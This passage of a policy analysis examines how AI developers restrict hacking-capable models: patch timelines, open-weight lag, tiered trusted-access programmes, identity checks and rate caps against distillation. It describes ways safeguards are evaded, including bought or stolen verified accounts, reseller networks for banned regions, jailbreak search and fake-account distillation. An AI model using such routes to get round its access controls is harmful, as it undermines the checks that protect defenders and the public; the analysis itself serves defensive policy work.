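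But Fable 5's classifiers blocked most hacking requests, so its release gave equal capability only to attackers who could get past them. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute did so at least partly within days. Novices probably couldn't, so defenders kept their head start over them until an open-weight model caught up. With a head start of six months (183 days), the same 59-day process finishes in time for any flaw that defenders find and report within 124 days, by about 9 August.

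Mozilla met the condition easily, because it shipped its fixes within two weeks of the launch and browsers usually update themselves. The open-source projects mostly did not meet it. By 2 November, 209 days after the launch, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and Anthropic notes that a released patch may not be widely installed. Mythos Preview made finding flaws faster, but maintainers still had to check the reports and write fixes, and users still had to install them.

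Installing patches quickly has become more urgent because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October experiment by this research group in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from China, turned public Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Anil Madhavapeddy makes the same point about open-source projects in general and calls for faster releases, in an article summarised in InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). Users who go 45 days without installing a patch can therefore be worse off than before it was published, because an attacker no longer needs a model that can find the flaw unaided.

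### How far behind open-weight models are

The table's figure of six to seven months is Epoch AI's estimate, published on 16 October, of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cybersecurity. In December, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models, based on general benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

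These estimates mainly measure different skills. A general index combines many kinds of test, and a model can do well on most of them and still be poor at breaking into a network. Epoch AI's own figures suggest that the difference in skills matters more than the choice of method. Its general index shows an average lag of four months since January, much shorter than its estimate for cybersecurity.

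The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions, but by 8 to 10 months on those with secret ones. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes it look closer to the leading models than it is.

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones differ partly because they are calculated differently. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb explains that one common method takes an open model's score and looks up when a closed model first reached it. Measured this way, the lag is shortest just after a strong open release and grows until the next one. The estimate also depends on whether the comparison includes models that only selected partners can use. Raschka's comparison covers only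 public models, so a model like Mythos Preview would not lengthen the lag even if it were far ahead.

The cybersecurity estimates are more relevant to hacking restrictions, and they show the gap between open-weight and closed models shrinking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that two Chinese models it tested, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months. With a lag of four months, open-weight models would have caught up with Mythos Preview in early August, and the 59-day process would have finished in time only for flaws reported by about 9 June.

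These lags are averages, so they cannot show when a particular model will lose its lead. Mythos Preview may have been further ahead than a typical new release. Anthropic wrote on 2 June that it expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI may have been quicker, since it judged on 1 September that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for hacking.

### What a licence can do

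When an open-weight model catches up, its developer has almost no way to restrict it, since anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the classifiers and caps and train away the refusals. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that the freedom to modify these models is also part of their appeal.

The only remaining restriction is the licence, the legal terms on which the developer offers the model file. A licence can forbid cyberattacks, and an identifiable company will usually obey it because the developer could sue. It will not deter a criminal who is already willing to break hacking laws. Companies that run open-weight models for customers can add their own checks, but an attacker can avoid those companies.

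Some developers appear to put little effort into even the safeguards available to them. In tests by the non-profit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

### Whether delay is worth anything

Restricting the leading closed models may seem pointless if open-weight models are only months behind and nobody can restrict them. Uren (2026) made this argument in June in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. That week, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had issued a warning. Uren took it as a sign that the agencies no longer thought it possible to keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users. On this reading, organisations should concentrate on being ready.

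The advice is sound, but it is also the best argument for delaying wider release, because preparation takes time. In a hypothetical example, a program has 100 flaws that a new model can find. If attackers and defenders get the model on the same day, attackers can choose from all 100. If defenders get it nine weeks earlier and fix ten flaws a week, only 10 are left for attackers to find. But the delay achieves almost nothing if defenders fix only one flaw a month, because about 98 are left.

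So the value of a delay depends largely on how fast defenders can work. The delay probably helped Firefox considerably, but it has done little so far for the open-source projects in Anthropic's ledger, which more maintainers would have helped more than a longer delay. Anthropic seems to have drawn a similar conclusion, since it said in June that it would steadily shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

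Releasing to selected partners first is also less useful if attackers already have good alternatives. Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic says that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, but that they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find. The UK institute's tests support Anthropic's claim about exploitation, since Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks.

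Uren's argument is stronger against permanent restrictions. Once an open-weight model can do everything Mythos Preview can, withholding Mythos Preview stops almost no attackers but still inconveniences defenders. The developer would then do better to release it and restrict only its newer models. Each model that is ahead in hacking creates a new gap of a few months, partly because rivals find it harder to copy a model by distillation when they can't buy access to it. Defenders have to use each of those gaps too, because stronger models find flaws that earlier ones missed.

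### Those left out

Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced hacking abilities to defend themselves. It had about 200 partners at the time, at most about 0.1% of that number.

Many of those without access to the model still benefit indirectly. Anyone who uses Firefox gets Mozilla's fixes, and choosing partners whose software has the most users spreads the benefit furthest. But a hospital or small manufacturer often also runs software written just for it, which no partner will inspect. Lindner expected AI-assisted attacks to hurt smaller companies most because they may be unable to keep up. Small security firms are also at a competitive disadvantage because larger rivals such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners and could build on the model months earlier.

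Every outside launch partner had its headquarters in the United States. The June expansion added organisations from other countries, but a decision in Washington could end their access, as the South Korean company's experience showed. Executives who protested against the June order wrote that it had "taken the best models away from defenders," according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

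Independent researchers could read Anthropic's test results for the model but couldn't repeat the tests to check its claims. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page description of Mythos Preview without putting the model on sale, the first time it had done so.

Since August, Anthropic has tried to reduce these drawbacks by sharing the model's results more widely than the model itself. Customers on its Enterprise plan can have Mythos 5 scan their code through a tool called Claude Security, which returns flaws and suggested fixes. Other security companies are building the model into their own products in the same way. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access, because a user who receives only a patch cannot steer the model towards writing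 an attack. The company also set up a fund of $35 million in Claude usage credits to help secure open-source software.

This makes misuse harder but doesn't rule it out. Anthropic intends the tool for code that customers own, but anyone can copy open-source code, and a list of its unpatched flaws would be valuable to an attacker. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment suggests that an open-weight model could do much of the remaining work. The arrangement also excludes people without an Enterprise plan, including many independent researchers. Direct access is still narrow. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, which announced Mythos 5.1 in September, described it as limited to "a small set of vetted organizations."

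## Identity checks for security and biology users

Anthropic picked about 200 partners by hand for Project Glasswing, which leaves out most of the people who defend computer systems. OpenAI and Anthropic also run trusted-access programmes, which loosen the safeguards for users who apply and pass customer verification. Separate programmes for biologists accept fewer kinds of applicant.

### OpenAI's programme, from pilot to Daybreak

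OpenAI opened its Trusted Access for Cyber pilot in February 2026. Individuals could pass an automated identity check to get fewer refusals on security work. Teams that wanted a more permissive model could ask to join an invite-only programme. OpenAI still forbade both groups to steal data, create malware or test systems without permission.

On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI promised in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) to expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work. The model could analyse compiled programs for malware or flaws without the source code. Only vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers could use it.

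GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May, at first for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the levels of access using a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Ordinary users who asked for a working attack on the flaw got a refusal or a warning. Approved defenders got the code, but the model refused to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber complied with that request too. OpenAI said the Cyber model wasn't meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so the top level mainly gave its users permission to make more kinds of request. For approved defenders, the safeguards were still supposed to block stealing passwords, hiding inside a compromised system, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems.

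Many defenders were still getting refusals from all the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). On 10 August, OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and added GPT-5.6-Cyber to the Red tier. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each configuration completed a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack.

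| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue removes the filters around Sol but not the refusals that OpenAI trained into the model, which stopped nearly all of these requests. The test shows that an attacker would gain far more from a Red account than from a Blue one. It covers only advanced attack work, so it doesn't measure how much Blue helps with everyday jobs such as analysing malware.

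OpenAI also published an example in which only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with the request. The user wanted a tool that bypasses the prompts protecting the Mac's password store and decrypts the cookies saved by Chrome. Thieves use such cookies to enter other people's accounts, and in May OpenAI had listed credential theft among the things it still blocked. An authorised tester might want the same tool to show a client what an intruder could take.

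The present rules are in the access guide that OpenAI keeps for Daybreak.

| Level | Who can get it | What the model will do | What stays off limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any user | Review and patch code, model threats | Most requests for working attacks |
| Daybreak Blue | Adults, businesses and governments | Analyse malware, respond to incidents, check reported flaws | Testing live systems; looser safeguards on the newest models |
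| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses | Authorised penetration testing and vulnerability research | Testing without the owner's permission |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with a separate approval | Similar work with a newer specialised model | The same |

Before approving an applicant, OpenAI may ask about their identity, organisation, security skills and planned work. It also weighs how much the applicant could strengthen security in general. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

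Blue has become less useful as the models have improved. It still reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but it does so on GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical for hacking, only inside an organisation that also has Red approval. It makes no difference on the GPT-6.2 models. OpenAI has also restricted who can get Red, which it described in August as open to approved individuals. Individuals can no longer apply, though a few have access as exceptions.

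### How the access is switched on

Approving an organisation's account does not turn Daybreak on. An administrator must then enable it for particular users or, if the organisation's own software calls the model, for a particular project. The user must also turn it on for the request. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, it is off by default, so an approved engineer who forgets to turn it on gets the same refusals as someone without approval.

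These steps limit the damage from a stolen login. If a company of 5,000 people enables Daybreak for 20, a thief who takes over one of the other 4,980 accounts gets a model with standard safeguards. But a thief who takes over an administrator's account can turn on Daybreak access. Requests made to GPT-6 Cyber through software must also come from approved network addresses.

Customers may not resell Daybreak or build it into products for outsiders. Security firms that do client work can join a separate partner programme, whose members include Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that the partner keeps the access and does the work for the client. One approval can therefore benefit many organisations that would never apply for access.

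### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic started its Cyber Verification Program in mid-April with a single level of access to some Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October, it divided the program into three tiers and added Claude Mythos 5.1 (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Anthropic announced the same day that existing Glasswing members move into the highest tier, Specialized Access.

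Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the guide for applicants, is more specific than OpenAI's about the evidence it wants.

| Tier | Who can apply | What Anthropic checks | What the model will do | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID, sometimes a live selfie; registration details for organisations; a description of the work | Respond to incidents, analyse malware, confirm reported flaws | Two days |
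| Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Also proof of professional security testing, staff background checks and stronger login security | Authorised penetration testing and attack development | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Also authority to test critical systems, in a review with the US government | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | None |

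An established testing firm can qualify for the Red Team tier with a recognised accreditation or public credit for finding a recent flaw. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates and evidence of recent work. Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. The programme loosens only the hacking safeguards, so an approved penetration tester faces the same biology blocks as anyone else.

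As with Daybreak, an administrator at a large customer assigns Defense Access to particular groups. On the smaller Team plan, it applies to every user, including those who do no security work. In the two higher tiers, every administrator counts towards the cap. If an organisation on Anthropic's developer platform exceeds the cap, it loses this access in every workspace until it is back within the cap.

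Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says in its guide how many applicants it has accepted, refused or left waiting. When OpenAI spoke of "thousands" and "hundreds" in April, it was describing the size it was expanding to. Anthropic says only that high demand has delayed Red Team reviews. Outsiders therefore can't work out an acceptance rate or a typical wait.

### Biology

OpenAI's first arrangement for biologists was its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, open to selected institutions that already had a contract with the company. The program's models gave them more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still blocked help with weapons. OpenAI admitted that its standard safeguards could create "high friction" for researchers doing useful work.

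In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model built for life-science research, to a few organisations. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) lists Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific among the first customers. Applicants had to do legitimate research, aim to improve human health and have strong security. On 5 June, Tarre's *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reported that eligible organisations worldwide could now get access.

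OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers, both for internal use. The Discovery tier covers everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments, and has stricter monitoring. The Research tier covers more advanced biology and includes the newer GPT-6 model, which only a limited set of organisations can use. For laboratories at US universities, the head of the laboratory applies through a separate route.

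Organisations that only want looser biology safeguards on OpenAI's general models apply separately. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks for proof of identity, employer and authority to apply, and for a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. OpenAI also asks the institution to confirm that it has controls against misuse by its own staff. The institution must report suspected misuse within 24 hours and, unless the law prevents it, cover certain costs if someone uses its access in breach of the terms. A company can set these conditions by itself, unlike the licences that governments issue to people who handle certain dangerous pathogens.

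Anthropic has moved more slowly. On 27 August, it offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists, but said that biologists and chemists would still be limited to its Opus models. It was working with the US government on an access programme for stronger models and had enrolled the first participants, but did not say how many. In September, IntuitionLabs (2026), a company that writes about AI in the life sciences, described this Life Sciences Verification Program as invite-only. By November, Anthropic was inviting life scientists to apply for Mythos 5.2, though its product page listed no tiers, evidence requirements or review times like those for security teams.

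### A real person, a real job and a permitted task

A passport and a live selfie can show that an applicant is a real person. A business register and a work email address can help show where that person works. None of these shows whether the owner of a particular computer has agreed to a particular test.

Suppose a penetration tester at a well-known firm has passed every check. On Monday, the tester asks the model to find a way into the patient website of a hospital that has hired the firm to test it. On Tuesday, the tester uses the same account and the same wording to ask about the website of another hospital, which hasn't agreed to a test. Monday's request is ordinary business, but acting on Tuesday's could be a crime. The only difference is the first hospital's agreement with the firm, which the model provider hasn't seen.

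The tester may have made an honest mistake, such as copying the wrong address or believing the contract covers both hospitals. Stronger identity checks would not catch either mistake, because the tester is who they claim to be.

In OpenAI's React example, GPT-5.5-Cyber accepted a request that included a website's address but no evidence of who owned it. The model tried the attack only on a local test server, but it also prepared a version for the live site. OpenAI requires customers to test only systems they own or have permission to test, and it can remove those who break the rule, but this leaves the decision about each task to the customer.

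Anthropic asks in-house and government testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Teams confirm this when they apply, so it is a general promise about tests that may not exist yet. Testing firms need a further approval before they use the model for clients. That approval covers a type of service, and the firm doesn't have to send Anthropic every client's consent.

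Better checks are possible. Anthropic already makes customers who use its models through a cloud provider run a command to prove that they administer the cloud account. A hospital could likewise place a code on its own website, and the model's provider could look for it before letting the model help attack the site. This would work reasonably well for planned tests of a single website, but it would be harder when a test covers thousands of machines, or when the customer's own software carries out the commands and the model's provider can't see which machine they reach.

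### How identity checks fail

The best price data concern the weakest kind of check, a code sent to a phone. Sellers use large banks of SIM cards to receive these codes and sell the results to people who want fake accounts. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduces an index that tracks the prices of such verifications on more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, the average price was:

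| Country | Price of one phone verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. Identity rules can therefore make fake accounts considerably more expensive, although five dollars wouldn't deter anyone with a serious plan. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts themselves, one large seller's verifications worked 21 percent of the time and another's more than 90 percent. At the average US price, a fake account costs little more than a dollar even if only one verification in five works.

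OpenAI and Anthropic ask for more than a phone code, but criminals also sell accounts that have passed stricter checks. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a shop offering TikTok accounts marked as having passed China's real-name registration. Another shop sells Google advertising accounts with unusually high trust levels for £5 to €300. A Daybreak Red account would presumably cost much more, because the seller would need to control an approved business or one of its employees. A criminal group could still find it worth paying several thousand dollars if it expects to earn far more from an attack.

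Forging documents is a more direct way to get past an identity check. Anthropic asks for the physical document, rejects photocopies and may ask for a live selfie, which makes a crude forgery less useful. It doesn't publish how many forgeries its checks catch or miss. Even a perfect document check would not stop someone from paying another person to apply with genuine documents.

An attacker can also steal the login of a genuine user who has already been approved. To guard against this, OpenAI has required everyone with an individual Daybreak account to log in with a hardware security key, a small physical device, since 1 September. Anthropic requires its Red Team customers to use login methods that resist phishing, in which a fake page tricks someone into giving away a password. Defense Access customers must do the same from 15 December. Until then, they can use software access keys that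 expire within seven days, so a thief who copies a new key could use it for up to a week.

Account sharing is harder to prevent because the approved user cooperates. A hardware key stops a stranger with a stolen password, but the user can still lend the key to a colleague. Seat caps limit how many accounts an organisation can enable, but several people could still use one account.

Insiders can pass identity checks without lying. According to press reports, one of the people who used Mythos Preview without permission in April worked for an Anthropic contractor, so confirming that person's identity and employer would probably not have kept them out. Background checks may exclude some people with a known history of misconduct, but monitoring and limits on each person's access are more useful against someone who becomes dishonest later.

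In the deterrence test, having to buy or steal an account still adds to C, the attacker's cost. But the account is in someone else's name, so verification does much less to raise q, the chance of being caught.

### What honest users pay

Anthropic approves some applicants quickly. AppSec Santa (2026), a website about software security, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. But Red Team applicants can expect to wait more than two weeks, and those who want to use Mythos through a cloud provider wait about another five business days. A company that discovers an intruder on Friday can't wait that long for help reproducing the attack. Anthropic reduces the problem by giving qualified applicants access to a lower tier while it reviews the rest of their application, but organisations still need to apply before an emergency.

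Verification also reduces users' privacy. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reports that an outside company, Persona, handles the document and selfie checks that Anthropic requires for certain features. Approved users then accept closer scrutiny of their work in return for access, and *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), from the French trade publication LeMagIT, focuses on this exchange. To use Mythos models, customers must normally let Anthropic keep their prompts and answers for 30 days. A security tester's records may describe unpatched flaws in a client's systems, which would make them valuable to a thief. Some customers are exempt, and Anthropic is preparing a system that would let customers store the data themselves while it runs automated checks.

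Independent security researchers can reach only the lowest tier at either company. A bug bounty hunter can get Defense Access or Daybreak Blue but can't apply for Red Team or Daybreak Red, however good their record. In biology, OpenAI's published routes are all for institutions, so a scientist between jobs has no obvious way to apply. University laboratories outside the United States can't use the academic route, so their institution needs an agreement with OpenAI.

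Blockport reports that Anthropic can ban accounts that connect from countries it doesn't support. A hospital in such a country may face the same criminals as a hospital in London, but it can't get the same help by proving who its staff are. Criminals can buy an account registered elsewhere, which an honest hospital is much less likely to do.

### Broad verification or small groups

OpenAI argues for admitting as many legitimate defenders as it can. In April, the company wrote that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves." Attackers can use existing models, so in its view defenders can't wait until a future model passes a risk threshold. It also argues that risk depends on the user as well as the model, and that clear criteria and automated checks are fairer than private decisions about whom to trust.

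The argument for limiting access to a small group, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, is that one wrong approval can do serious damage. A provider with a few known partners can examine each one's security, learn what normal use looks like and call someone when the use changes. An automated check covers only a document and an application form, and an attacker can prepare both.

In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people apply for access and 100 of them are attackers. An automated check stops 95 percent of attackers and wrongly rejects 5 percent of defenders, so it admits 5 attackers and 9,405 defenders. A committee that hand-picks 200 applicants may admit no attackers, but it leaves out 9,700 defenders. If the access only makes malware analysis easier, the five attackers gain little and the automated check is the better choice. If the access gives them a model that completes 95 percent of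 advanced attack requests, those five could do more harm than thousands of extra defenders can prevent.

The two companies have reached similar compromises. Anthropic now accepts individuals for its lowest tier and aims to decide within two days. OpenAI reserves its strongest hacking model for organisations that it has approved twice. In a late April headline quoted by AppSec Santa, TechCrunch accused OpenAI of limiting access after "dissing Anthropic" for doing the same. Offering modest help widely while restricting the strongest help is sensible, provided the lower tier doesn't become so weak that defenders stop applying.

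How much access each tier should give depends on how much verification reduces misuse. OpenAI's announcements from February to August and Anthropic's guide include no measurement of this. OpenAI's completion rates show what a model will do for approved users, and the Cambridge index shows what some fake accounts cost, but neither shows how many attacks verification prevented.

A provider could learn more by comparing confirmed misuse before and after it began requiring an identity check for a particular ability. It would also have to publish how many accounts it examined, since closer monitoring of verified users would uncover more misuse even if their behaviour were no worse. Even then, a fall in recorded misuse could be partly due to attackers moving to open-weight models.

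## Caps on use and fake accounts: the copying of Claude

Most people who use a hosted model never apply for trusted access, and the provider may know little more than their email address and payment card. It can still set a rate cap, which limits how much each of them can use the model. Providers set caps mainly to share out computing power, but caps are also a defence against distillation, the training of one model on a stronger one's answers. The campaigns to copy Claude show that a cap does little against a company that can open thousands of accounts.

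### What a cap counts

The provider's servers count each account's use over a set period, in either requests or tokens. Once an account reaches its limit, the servers refuse further requests, slow them down or charge extra until the period ends. Tokens are the better measure, because one request can be for a single word or for a day's programming.

The provider must also decide whose use to add together. Suppose it allows 100 requests a day and someone opens 50 accounts with one payment card. If the cap applies to each account, that person can send 5,000 requests a day. If it applies to each card, they can send only 100, but a firm that pays for 50 employees with one company card is also limited to 100. A provider can give a registered organisation a larger shared limit based on its size, though a fraudster can register several organisations.

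Caps work best when each account, card or organisation belongs to one user. But one user can spread work over many accounts and keep each below the cap. Several people can also share one account, which is tempting when a subscription has a flat monthly fee.

### The campaigns against Claude

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude on an industrial scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average is modest:

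16,000,000 ÷ 24,000 ≈ 670 exchanges per account

Over a month, 670 exchanges per account would be about 22 a day, which an ordinary programmer could easily use. Anthropic doesn't say how long the accounts were active or what caps applied to them, but a cap low enough to stop them at that number would also have stopped many paying customers.

Moonshot's accounts were much busier than the other developers'. Moonshot made over 3.4 million exchanges through only "hundreds" of accounts. If it had 500, they averaged about 6,800 exchanges each, compared with about 560 for the others. A cap on each account's use might have hampered Moonshot until it opened more accounts, but it would hardly have affected the other developers.

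A larger campaign began two months later. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a letter from Anthropic to two US senators. In it, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, of making more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, or about 26 exchanges per account per day for 45 days. The campaign was about 1.7 times as large as the previous three combined, even though Anthropic had already published its findings and described its defences.

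According to Anthropic, the developers in the February report got access from resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

Anthropic treats copying as a safety problem because a developer that trains on Claude's answers gains some of Claude's abilities without its safeguards. The February campaigns mainly targeted coding, reasoning and tool use, not knowledge of weapons. But Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its programming ability, so answers about ordinary code could still help a rival build a model good at hacking. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to object, since models trained on Claude's answers compete with its own.

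### What the ban on China stopped

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The ban stops those companies from buying access openly and gives Anthropic clear grounds for closing their accounts, but they still used Claude through resellers.

The ban may not even have made Claude more expensive for those who evade it. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the resellers, known as "transfer stations," charge a fraction of the official price. The ban probably most affects Chinese firms and researchers who obey it, but Anthropic has published no estimate of how many users the ban turns away.

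On 8 September, three US agencies accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, along with the three companies that Anthropic had named in February, of copying US models. Their joint advisory was NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies said the six companies had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness." When a provider blocked one route, the companies' software automatically switched to another.

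The advisory also says that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Fable 5 launched with a classifier that was supposed to send suspected distillation requests to a weaker model, so if the accusation is right, a lot of copying got past it. The copying apparently happened quickly, because Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported the same accusation on 24 July, just over three weeks after Fable 5 returned to service.

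The agencies' evidence is uneven. SecureWorld points out that they infer the Chinese government's awareness without presenting direct evidence of it. Some of the dates must also be wrong. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but neither was released before August 2025.

China rejected the accusations the next day, as Associated Press (2026) reported. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman called them a deliberate attack on the country's AI development. Chinese officials had been more conciliatory in private, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne. A US official said that at a meeting in July, the Chinese officials told US officials that distillation was a standard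 technique and that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

Distillation is a standard technique that American companies use to make smaller versions of their own models. The US objects to fake accounts, evasion of regional bans and use that breaks the providers' terms. In June, Osmonbekov (2026) reported that US export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale, which left providers largely responsible for preventing it.

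The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Open-weight models trail closed ones by a few months, and if Washington is right, stopping distillation could noticeably lengthen that lag. If distillation is only one factor among several, even a perfect defence would lengthen it much less.

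### Which harms need a lot of use

A cap delays an attack in proportion to how much use the attack needs. The table assumes a limit of 100 exchanges per account per day. The first total is the size of the Alibaba campaign, and the other two are invented for illustration.

| Aim | Exchanges needed | Time with one account | Time with 1,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a model on Alibaba's scale | 28.8 million | 789 years | 288 days |
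| Look for flaws in 10,000 companies' systems | 500,000 | Almost 14 years | 5 days |
| Get help with one weapon | 50 | Less than a day | Less than a day |

The cap makes mass copying and mass scanning impractical for anyone with a single account, but it is much less effective against someone with a thousand. It doesn't stop someone from getting help with the weapon, because even a cap of five exchanges a day would delay those 50 questions by only ten days, and most customers would find the model useless. A break-in at a single company is also hard to prevent with a cap, because a programming model can work for hours on one request.

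Some useful copying takes far fewer exchanges than Alibaba's campaign used. The Reuters investigation describes a 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They turned these into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to train one of Alibaba's models further. Under the cap in the table, one account could collect 5,000 answers in 50 days. A cap can therefore slow the copying of a wide range of abilities, but not of one narrow skill.

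A cap may also give some indirect protection against people using the model to develop weapons. An attacker usually needs a jailbreak, and finding one can take many attempts. In tests of Anthropic's first-generation weapons classifiers, testers made about 53,000 attempts for each high-risk flaw they found. An attacker limited to one account and 100 attempts a day would need almost a year and a half to make that many. But an attacker who copies a published jailbreak can skip the search.

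### Making extra accounts expensive

Since an attacker can get round a cap by opening more accounts, the provider has to make extra accounts expensive or short-lived. The number of accounts needed is

accounts = total exchanges ÷ (exchanges per account per day × days before a ban)

Suppose a new account costs $5, a high estimate given that a phone verification for a fake US account averaged 26 cents in 2025. If all 25,000 accounts in the Alibaba campaign had survived for 45 days, they would have cost $125,000. If Anthropic had banned each one after two days, the operators would have needed about 560,000 accounts, which would have cost $2.8 million. A large company could pay that, but it would also have to open about 12,500 accounts a day without anyone noticing.

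The price of using the model also matters. At Fable 5's prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 28.8 million exchanges would cost about $1.7 million if each used 1,000 input and 1,000 output tokens. That is cheap compared with developing a leading model, and the US agencies say that Chinese companies cut the cost further by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers.

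Little is known about how fast providers ban these accounts. The Alibaba campaign lasted 45 days, but neither Anthropic's February report nor Freifeld's account of the letter gives the dates of any bans, so some accounts may have lasted the whole time and others only a day. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Leaving such accounts open for a while can help a provider find the rest of the network, but it also gives the copier more answers.

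Faster bans depend on recognising which accounts belong together. DeepSeek's accounts had shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times, and Anthropic traced them to particular researchers. The content of requests can also connect accounts. A single request for careful data analysis is harmless, so there is no reason for a classifier that reads one request at a time to block it, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts are a strong sign that someone is collecting training data. Caps can help detection because they force a copier to use more accounts, which leaves more links between them.

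Anthropic now uses classifiers to look for such patterns, and it shares what it finds with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. It has also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which fraudsters exploited most often. The US agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. These methods work less well against resellers, because a reseller's account may carry requests from a copier and from many unrelated customers.

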